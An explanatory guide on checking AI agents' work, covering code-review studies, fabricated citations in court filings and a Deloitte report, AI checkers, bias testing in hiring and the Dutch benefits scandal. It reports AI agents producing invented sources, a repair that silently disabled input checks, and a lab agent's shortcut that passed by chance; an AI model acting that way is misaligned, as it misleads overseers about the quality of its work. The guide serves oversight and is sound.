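Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved the defect (62%, compared with 43% when they missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures reviewers by their keystrokes could therefore give careful reviewers a low score.

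Skill in Python predicted success. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although only seven were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked the code in some way beyond running the required tests. The table shows how far participants got in the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

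| Where the check stopped | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it properly | 4 |

More than half of the failures followed general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. People fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28%, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks seem to have been better targeted, and they understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because every participant received the feedback.

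A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11 (9%). The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Records of real code reviews suggest a similar decline over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The analysis does not show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes, so the reviewers may have learned which of the agents' changes were safe.

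Reviewers may not notice such a change in themselves. About half of the developers surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they scrutinise AI-written code more strictly than human code, but they did not report using more kinds of check. The volume of changes probably matters too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that another person reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, but less than 30% of those from contributors who ran fleets of agents.

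### Signs of quality that mislead

People usually have to understand a subject to write about it clearly, so readers treat clear writing as evidence of understanding. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) reviews research showing that AI can produce clear writing without the accuracy that readers infer from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or just the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was correct. The same thing happens with code. A programmer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes colleagues who check whether code "looks professional" and then approve it faster.

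A real citation can still mislead. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that lookup tools for court cases do not check whether a case supports the argument. In a report with 80 footnotes, the reviewer may look up a few, find they exist, and assume the rest are sound.

Passing tests are good evidence, but only about the cases they cover. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes faults in programs that had worked in a demonstration, including outdated software packages and a repair that silently turned off the checks on user input. Only people who had set aside time to read the code caught them. Tests are weaker evidence when the agent writes them, because an agent that has misunderstood a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in the test.

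A sensible plan can also reassure people too much. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But a plan may include the step "subtract refunds" while the finished program ignores refunds. Someone following the agent's trace during the run might notice the difference, but a later reviewer has to check the program or its results.

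Failing tests or a muddled plan are good reasons to check the work more closely, but a reviewer has only weak grounds to stop checking because the tests pass or the plan is clear.

### A check in seven steps

The main lesson from the programming study is to decide what to look for before starting the check. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test a procedure, but the steps below address the points where their participants went wrong and some failures from outside the laboratory.

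1. Restate the requirements from the original request, without using the agent's summary.
2. List what would be true if the work were wrong.
3. Open the sources, and check that they support the claims and are up to date.
4. Recompute the key figures by another route.
5. Test edge cases, meaning unusual or extreme inputs.
6. Check what the agent left out.
7. Correct the cause of any error, then check the work again.

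In one of the study's tasks, for example, participants needed a program to total each member's charges from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled amounts. The agent's program ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations, instead of subtracting them. The illustration below uses a gym and invented amounts.

The reviewer first restates the rule: approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't change it. The agent might report that the program "adds up approved charges and excludes refunds and cancellations". A reviewer who started from that summary could easily miss the defect, because excluding entries is correct for cancellations but wrong for refunds, which should be subtracted.

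Next, the reviewer lists possible errors and how each would show up. If the program mishandled refunds, a member who got all their money back would still have a positive total. If it mishandled cancellations, a cancelled charge would change a member's total. The reviewer uses these predictions to choose which tests to run.

The sources here are the gym's billing rules and its charge records. The reviewer checks that the rules are current and looks at how the records store refunds. If a $30 refund is stored as −30, a program that subtracts it will mistakenly add $30 to the total.

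A reviewer who recomputes the figures needs a method that doesn't repeat the agent's error. Suppose the month's records contain $60,000 in approved charges, $2,400 in refunds and $1,500 in cancelled charges. The agent's totals add up to $60,000, and rerunning the program won't change that. But if all the payments and refunds went through the bank that month, the bank statement will show net receipts of $57,600. The $2,400 gap equals the refunds, which suggests that the agent didn't subtract them.

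A few small tests can confirm it.

| Test entries for one member | Correct total | Agent's total | Reveals the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 approved | $80 | $80 | No |
| $80 approved, $30 cancelled | $80 | $80 | No |
| $80 approved, $80 refunded | $0 | $80 | Yes |
| $80 approved, $30 refunded, $20 cancelled | $50 | $80 | Yes |

The test with only a cancelled charge checks for a real risk, but it can't reveal this defect. A reviewer who ran no other test would have approved a faulty program.

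Nine of the 12 people who had this defect resolved it, the best result for any of the six tasks. The worst result was for a program that combined overlapping classes in a gym's timetable. One person in 12 found the defect, which was that the program also merged back-to-back classes. Testing it with one class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 would have exposed the error. Exact boundaries are worth testing in almost any work that involves dates, limits or thresholds.

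To find omissions, the reviewer can compare the number of members in the records with the number in the results. Suppose one member has no charges this month but receives a $30 refund for an earlier charge. The program may leave that member out. If the original request doesn't cover this case, the reviewer has to ask whoever set the task what the gym wants, because testing can't determine that.

The last step is to correct the rule for refunds, rather than just the one total that looked wrong, and run every test again. Suppose the agent now subtracts everything that isn't an approved charge. The full-refund test gives the correct $0, but the member with an $80 charge and a $30 cancellation wrongly gets a total of $50. A reviewer who reran only the failed test would miss this new error. The gym should also check whether it has already sent bills based on the old program.

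Not every output needs all seven steps. When time is short, it's probably best to restate the requirements and run one test for the most damaging plausible error. In the study, participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 tasks where they tested a risk specific to the requirements, but hardly ever when they ran only general checks. The people who ran specific tests may also have been better programmers, which could explain part of the difference.

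### False sources in court filings and the Deloitte report

Courts have the best public record of unchecked AI work. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

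The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and does not consider the problem major. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes only decisions in which the court addressed the use of AI and, with few exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore can't show how many false citations went unnoticed.

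Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to find. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models gave up points the client didn't need to concede, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions a court had since set aside. Checking that each cited case exists would catch none of these errors.

A corrected document can still contain the original errors, as a Delaware case shows. According to the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer used AI to revise a brief and filed it without verifying the citations. The opposing side pointed out made-up quotations and legal claims. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but it only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases. It cited one decision as being about the interests of company managers, when the decision was about the use of company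 money for personal benefit.

The lawyer knew a lot about AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. According to Brinsa, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm.

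Opening the cited decisions before each filing would have exposed the errors. In another American case, described by Masnick in *ai hallucinations*, lawyers replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them. If a lawyer's method produced the first false citation, using it again for the correction may well produce another.

The Australian government had a similar problem with a report from the consulting firm Deloitte, which it had hired to review the computer system behind its rules for jobseekers on welfare. The 237-page report came out in July 2025. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, explains that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, became suspicious when he saw a book credited to a law professor there. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field.

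The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released emails containing a journalist's list of the errors. The report cited two nonexistent books, attributed to the professor, on six pages. It also cited an article, attributed to another academic, that appeared not to exist. It gave the wrong title for a real article about the conditions attached to welfare and used that article to support a point about software design. The report also contained an invented quotation from a judge. The department asked Deloitte to refund the final payment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed.

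Deloitte told the Department of Finance in a letter that its staff had used AI tools to complete and format citations and to shorten the summary of a court case. These tasks seem clerical, which may be why nobody checked the results closely enough. All the team members had received training that stressed comparing AI output with its sources. Deloitte added that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others, and that a further check after the complaint found more. In a later apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

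Searching a library catalogue would have exposed the nonexistent books in minutes. A reviewer would have had to open the real article to see that it did not support the point, and to check the judge's words against the judgment. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not change its findings. That may be true, but it suggests that the findings never depended on those sources, which a reader could not have known from the footnotes.

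The table matches each kind of error with the step most likely to catch it.

| Error | Where it occurred | Step that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Source that does not exist | Many court filings, Deloitte's report | Look up every source |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Delaware brief, Deloitte's report | Open the source and read the relevant part |
| Court decision that is no longer valid | Tests of AI-written briefs | Check the date and what later courts decided |
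| Good argument that the AI dropped | Tests of AI-written briefs | Compare the brief with earlier filings |
| Correction that keeps the error | Delaware brief | Correct the cause, then check against the source again |

### Using a second AI model as a checker

A reviewer might want to hand the more tedious of these steps to another AI model. This can work well, because a model will read material that people tend to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the computer code behind a paper and found faults in it. One wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out", and that the paper's core data would be wrong if the AI was right.

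The scientists did not always confirm AI checkers' findings themselves. One used Claude Code to check an AI reviewer's claim, and another had not read all the code and could not be certain. Somebody still has to verify what an AI checker reports.

AI reviewers do much worse when the fault is something missing or unwarranted. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns that experts judged valid. Given the same changes to these files, the best of three AI reviewers raised 3.9% of those concerns, and all three together raised 6.9%. About 25% of the human comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of the AI comments. The AI reviewers were much more likely to comment on formatting.

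The comparison favours people because it counts only the concerns that people raised and ignores any valid ones that only the AI noticed. Instruction files are also unusually hard to check, because no test can show whether a rule ought to exist. Even so, an AI checker's failure to report anything missing is very weak evidence that nothing is.

A second model used to check the first may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. These matching errors were more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Choosing a checker from a different developer should help, but shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve.

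Using a different type of checker doesn't necessarily solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI system for scoring work against set criteria. The two kinds were wrong in many of the same places, so combining them gained little. Looking inside the models may not help either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used probes, simple tools that read a model's internal activity, to judge whether claims were true. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers, and harder to detect.

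Disagreement between two models at least alerts a reviewer to look closer. Two models can also agree because both are wrong in the same way, but people tend to assume that agreeing models are right. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people saw separate predictions based on different kinds of data. They relied on the AI more when the predictions agreed, even though agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right.

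People can also reject correct advice from one model because another agrees with their wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. When a team's wrong answer matched one system's answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) finds that people conformed most when a panel of AI advisers was unanimous, and that a single dissenting adviser partly relieved the pressure to conform. On some tasks, following the unanimous panel also made people more accurate, so agreement between models can be useful evidence, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

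Agreement that builds up gradually can also be misleading. The experiment in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggests that people may feel they are gaining evidence as more AI agents adopt the same view, even when there is no new information. An organisation could unintentionally create this effect by showing a reviewer approvals from several checkers one after another.

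A checker's approval may also lead people to check less themselves. In the interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who trusted AI to clear up defects said they now reviewed code at a higher level and worried less. That division of work is sensible if the AI finds the defects, but nobody is looking for the ones it misses.

Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, and a person reviewing it alone catches 40 and misses 60. The table shows how many errors would remain with an AI checker, if the person fixes everything it flags.

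| AI checker flags | Person catches 40% of the rest | Person skims and catches 10% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 errors | 30 get through | 45 get through |
| 20 errors | 48 get through | 72 get through |

The better checker reduces the number of missed errors even if the person reviewing the work starts to skim. The weaker checker leads to more missed errors than having no checker, unless the person still catches at least 25% of the errors it leaves. An organisation can find out which situation it is in by planting errors in the work and counting how many get past both the checker and the person.

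People may start ignoring a checker that raises too many false alarms. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described being flooded with them and then missing real issues "because you start ignoring the feedback". It helps to require the checker to supply evidence that a person can confirm quickly, such as the input that breaks the program or the passage that contradicts the claim.

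The checker should receive the original request and the finished work, but not the agent's explanation of why the work is correct. It can look up all 80 footnotes in a report and list sources that it can't find or that don't seem to match the report. The reviewer should finish their own list of possible errors before reading the checker's results. In the billing example, a checker might report no problems because it also took "refunded" to mean "cancelled", but a reviewer who had already planned to test a full refund would still find the defect.

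## Checking for bias

An agent's work can pass every check for errors and still be biased. Suppose an agent advises against hiring an applicant because all her experience is in small companies. The manager reads her CV, confirms that this is true and rejects her. Over a year, the agent gives the same reason for many women and hardly ever for men with similar CVs. This bias shows only when the applications are compared, so a manager who reads them one at a time won't find it.

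Bias against a group is a systematic disadvantage that relevant differences between people do not explain. A reviewer can usually find an ordinary error, such as a wrong bank account number, by checking the individual case. Group bias tends to appear only when someone compares many cases, because each of the agent's decisions may look like a reasonable judgment call on its own.

### Where group bias comes from

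Models learn from records of past decisions, which may contain prejudice. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which became public knowledge in 2018, learned from about ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked down applications from women.

Records also depend on where people looked. Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 applications from each of two groups, and 1,000 in each group contain a mistake. If officials check 30% of the first group's applications and 10% of the second's, they will find about 300 mistakes in the first group and 100 in the second. A model that learns from those totals will treat the first group as three times as risky as the second. If officials then use the model's scores to choose whom to check, the new records will seem to confirm the old ones.

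Removing the protected trait from the data may not help, because other facts can act as proxies for it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a postal code, which looks neutral but may be correlated with ethnicity. A language model can also infer the trait from a name, a school or a student society.

Developers can also choose the wrong thing to predict. American hospitals selected patients for extra care using a system that predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it underrated the needs of Black patients, because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. A hiring tool that predicts how long people will stay in a job could have a similar fault if a hostile workplace has driven one group out.

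The wording of the task is the one source of bias that the user controls directly. If a manager asks for candidates with "an unbroken career", the agent will mark down parents who took time off, most of whom are women. Vague instructions leave more room for the model's own bias. *BiasLab* (2026) tests language models with opposing framings of workplace questions and finds a consistent lean on contested topics, including gaps in employment. A manager who asks only for "the strongest candidates" may not realise that the model leans one way on career breaks.

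### Comparing selection rates

Suppose an agent shortlists 120 of 400 applicants from group A (30%) and 63 of 300 from group B (21%). The ratio of the two rates is 21/30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group with the lower rate. At group A's rate, the agent would have shortlisted 90 people from group B, 27 more than it did.

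The ratio alone can mislead when numbers are small. If an agent shortlists three of ten applicants from one group and two of ten from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one different decision would have closed the gap. A significance test takes the numbers into account:

*z* = (*p*A − *p*B) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)].

Here *p*A and *p*B are the two selection rates, *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall selection rate, 183/700 or about 26%. This gives *z* = 0.09/0.0336 ≈ 2.7. If the agent selected from both groups at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one comparison in 100.

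Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the test does not show what caused it. Group B may have had less relevant experience, or more of its members may have applied for posts with few places. Either would be confounding, as in the warehouse safety course.

A ratio above 0.80 does not rule out bias either. If an agent shortlists 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 4,500 of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.90, but *z* is about 7 and the gap is 500 people.

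The guideline is losing its official status. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job discrimination law, approved a final rule in December 2026 to rescind the guidelines on selection procedures. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) had concluded that the guidelines rested on an unconstitutional reading of the law.

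Employers still have a legal reason to compare selection rates. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that liability for disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others, will outlast the guidelines. The 0.80 threshold was always a rule of thumb, and employers can keep using it as one.

### Comparing errors, and why fairness measures conflict

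The same shortlist can look fair or unfair depending on how many people in each group were qualified. The table compares group A with two possible versions of group B.

| | Group A | Group B, if 84 are qualified | Group B, if 120 are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Qualified | 160 (40%) | 84 (28%) | 120 (40%) |
| Shortlisted | 120 (30%) | 63 (21%) | 63 (21%) |
| Qualified people who reach the shortlist | 80 of 160 (50%) | 42 of 84 (50%) | 42 of 120 (35%) |
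| Unqualified people who reach the shortlist | 40 of 240 (17%) | 21 of 216 (10%) | 21 of 180 (12%) |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 67% | 67% | 67% |

If 120 members of group B are qualified, a qualified applicant has a 35% chance of reaching the shortlist in group B and a 50% chance in group A, so the agent is overlooking good people in group B. If only 84 are qualified, the chance is 50% in both groups, and the gap in selection rates comes from the difference in qualifications. An unqualified applicant from group A is still more likely to reach the shortlist than one from group B.

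That remaining difference follows from arithmetic. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of its qualified members who reach the shortlist, and *v* the share of its shortlisted members who are qualified. For each applicant, the shortlist contains *qt* qualified people and therefore *qt*(1 − *v*)/*v* unqualified ones. Dividing by the unqualified share of the group gives

share of unqualified people shortlisted = [*q*/(1 − *q*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *t*.

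If two groups have the same *t* and *v* but a different *q*, this figure must differ between them, unless the agent never shortlists an unqualified person. An employer whose agent sometimes shortlists unqualified people therefore cannot equalise all three measures when *q* differs.

Equalizing selection rates causes another conflict because it can give qualified people in the two groups different chances of being shortlisted. Suppose 84 members of group B are qualified, and the employer shortlists 27 more people from that group to raise its selection rate to 30%. If 12 of those 27 are qualified, a qualified member of group B has a 64% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 50% in group A.

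The employer has to decide which measure matters most, preferably before seeing the results. For a shortlist, it makes sense to start with how often qualified people in each group get through, because missing out is the main harm to applicants. For a fraud check, how often the system flags innocent people in each group matters more.

Finding out who was qualified is harder than the calculation. An employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done, and managers' past ratings may be biased in the same way as the agent. The employer can instead have specialists assess a random sample of rejected and shortlisted applications, with names and other signs of group membership removed.

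### The paired test

A paired test checks whether a sign of group membership changes the outcome. The tester submits the same case twice, in separate sessions, changing only that sign. Researchers used the method on employers long before they used it on AI. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than similar CVs with typically Black names.

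Suppose a company submits each of 200 past applications to the agent twice, once under a name typical of group A and once under a name typical of group B. The agent shortlists only the group A version in 26 pairs and only the group B version in ten. The outcome is the same in the other 164 pairs. Overall, the agent shortlists 16 more applications under group A names than under group B names, a difference of eight percentage points.

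If the name made no difference, the 36 changed outcomes would split about evenly between the two directions. Here *z* = (26 − 10)/√36 ≈ 2.7, so chance is again an unlikely explanation. The number of changed outcomes means little without their direction, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. The company should also submit some files twice unchanged to measure how often that happens.

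Repeating the whole test gives a steadier estimate for each application. But running 200 applications five times does not give 1,000 independent results, so the company still needs enough different applications.

In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) checked for bias by giving GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a patient's case with and without demographic details. The model's answers stayed similar in meaning.

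Names are imperfect signals because they can also suggest age or social class, and some fit more than one group. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) therefore added student societies and heritage clubs to the CVs in a hiring experiment. Each added signal makes the candidate's group clearer but may also change how strong the candidate looks.

A paired test also misses any proxy that the tester leaves unchanged. If an agent marks down applicants from a particular postal code, it marks down both versions of the application equally and the test finds no difference. Comparing selection rates would detect the resulting gap but not its cause, so an organisation needs both tests. Paired tests have a further problem with agents that search the web, because the agent will find nothing about an invented person.

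### Whether human review removes the bias

Many employers rely on human review to catch biased AI recommendations. The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether such review works. In each of four hiring tasks, 528 online participants in the US had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were men with equally good CVs, two white and two from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who rejected him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, so an uneven choice in one task was not evidence of bias.

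Participants saw no recommendations in the first task and simulated AI recommendations in the other three. The researchers based the "moderate" bias on what they had measured in three real language models. The table gives their statistical model's estimates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | Choices that favoured white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
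| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9% |

Participants followed the moderately biased AI almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations poor often shifted towards them, and hiring experience made no measurable difference.

The candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI's suggestion without choosing a worse candidate. They might have resisted a recommendation to choose a weaker one. Real recruiters also have more at stake than online participants. But employers often choose between candidates of similar quality, and a biased agent can determine many of those choices without anyone noticing.

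The university also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations. This is weak evidence for using such tests in training, because none of the individual comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant.

Professionals did not correct a biased AI either. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both traits.

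The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic kind that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow either kind of AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, which gave them a reason to follow advice that seemed accurate. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

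The fair AI reduced gender bias, so AI advice can make decisions more equal, but it did not reduce nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they could override the AI to suit that preference.

People may also accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. In their experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. This pattern did not appear in a later study with Dutch civil servants.

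Selective adherence can bias decisions even when the agent is unbiased. Suppose an agent wrongly rates 100 good teachers in each of two groups as poor. If the reviewer corrects 40 of those errors in one group and 20 in the other, 60 good teachers in the first group and 80 in the second keep the wrong rating. An organisation therefore has to test the final decisions as well as the agent's recommendations.

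AI advice can also leave a gap unchanged. In a 2023 experiment by Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The patient was a white man for half the physicians and a Black woman for the rest. The physicians answered four questions about the case and could then revise their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice or asking it questions.

| | White male patient | Black female patient | Gap |
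|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before the advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| Correct answers after the advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both groups. The physicians did better with the Black woman from the start, though an earlier study with the same videos had led the researchers to expect the reverse. They suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

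With 25 physicians in each group and a single case, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in the gap. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may explain some of the improvement.

### How Dutch caseworkers missed a pattern

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities began using a risk model to find incorrect applications for childcare benefits. According to Amnesty International, the model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. The government later argued that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International rejects that argument because citizenship affected the score.

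The system approved low-risk applications automatically and sent the riskiest to a caseworker, who could label the applicant a fraudster. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family. The caseworkers did not know why an application had received a high score.

The caseworkers also could not easily notice the pattern. The authorities could reclaim all the benefits a family had received over a missing signature. A caseworker who found this fault in a foreign parent's file could follow the rules and still take part in discrimination, because a Dutch parent's file with the same fault might have gone through automatically. Somebody had to compare the selected applications with those the system had approved to see the difference.

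People also added to the bias. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of fraud detection, so officials had a reason to pursue weak cases.

The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the cabinet admitted that people with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face investigation. The risk model was only one cause, alongside harsh rules and officials who ignored warnings. But citizenship was in the model's list of inputs, so even a basic audit should have found it.

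### Holding the data and acting on a finding

Someone has to keep records of all the agent's decisions, including those about people it rejected or never passed to a reviewer. For an employer, this could be an analyst who works outside the hiring team. The analyst needs each applicant's demographic group, the agent's recommendation, the final decision, and the version of the model and instructions in use. Neither the agent nor the reviewer should see the demographic data. In the EU, ethnicity is sensitive data under privacy law, so the employer needs a specific legal basis for recording it.

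Outsiders are unlikely to check for bias on the employer's behalf. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, reports that the EEOC used employers' demographic data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, but voted in December 2026 to stop collecting it. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the Washington experiment, told her university that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible".

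How often to test depends mainly on the number of decisions. An employer needs about 370 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 30% and 21%. At 50 applicants a month from each group, reaching that number takes over seven months. A paired test does not need new applicants, so the employer can run one before the agent starts work and after every change to the model, the instructions or the selection criteria.

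Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If an employer tests each month's applicants separately and treats any result below the 5% significance level as evidence of bias, a fair agent has about a 46% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. It is better to set the schedule and threshold in advance, and to follow up a borderline result with a paired test.

When a test finds a gap that chance is unlikely to explain, the organization should suspend the agent's part in those decisions while it investigates. People should not lose out because of the pause. A benefits office, for example, can keep paying families while it rechecks their files.

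To trace the cause, the employer can then rerun old applications with one thing changed at a time, such as the postal code or a phrase in the instructions. It can also measure the gap at each stage of the process. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) does this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, by comparing the candidates an AI recommends, recruiters' assessments of those recommendations, and the candidates recruiters add through their own searches. If the gap first appears when recruiters choose, replacing the model won't fix it.

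Correcting the agent does not help the people it has already rejected. In the shortlisting example, the gap amounts to 27 people, but nobody knows which 27, so the employer has to reopen all 237 rejections in group B. If the cause was a rule against career breaks, the employer should also reopen the applications from group A that the rule excluded. It should then apply the corrected criteria to everyone. Adding points for one group would create a new problem, and US law forbids adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

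Reopening decisions gets harder as time passes. The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. Amnesty International reported that some would have to wait years because the procedure was so complex.

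## Supervising an agent while it works

Approving an agent's actions, watching its run and auditing the record afterwards make different demands on a supervisor.

| | Approving actions | Watching the run | Auditing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor needs | Enough information to judge the next action | Signs of trouble that appear while there is still time to stop | A full record, and time to reconstruct the work |
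| How it usually fails | The supervisor approves a harmful action out of habit | The supervisor notices too late or watches the wrong thing | The harm is permanent, or the supervisor checks only the result |
| Where it works best | A few costly or irreversible actions | Long runs with clear signs of progress and a reliable way to stop | Reversible work |

### What a biology laboratory learned

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tested coding agents on ordinary lab tasks. The team ran the agents under set conditions and studied their outputs and traces afterwards, rather than watching them continuously, so the fieldwork is more informative about auditing than about live supervision.

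In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

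The same shortcut could give a badly wrong result on other data. Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 3. An agent that measures only the third fly gets the right answer, but one that measures only the fifth overstates the effect by two thirds.

Audits like this take a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words.

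A supervisor could also watch plots during a run. In another task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "on the ground" or "swinging". The lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines had risen and fallen together, he would have known at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

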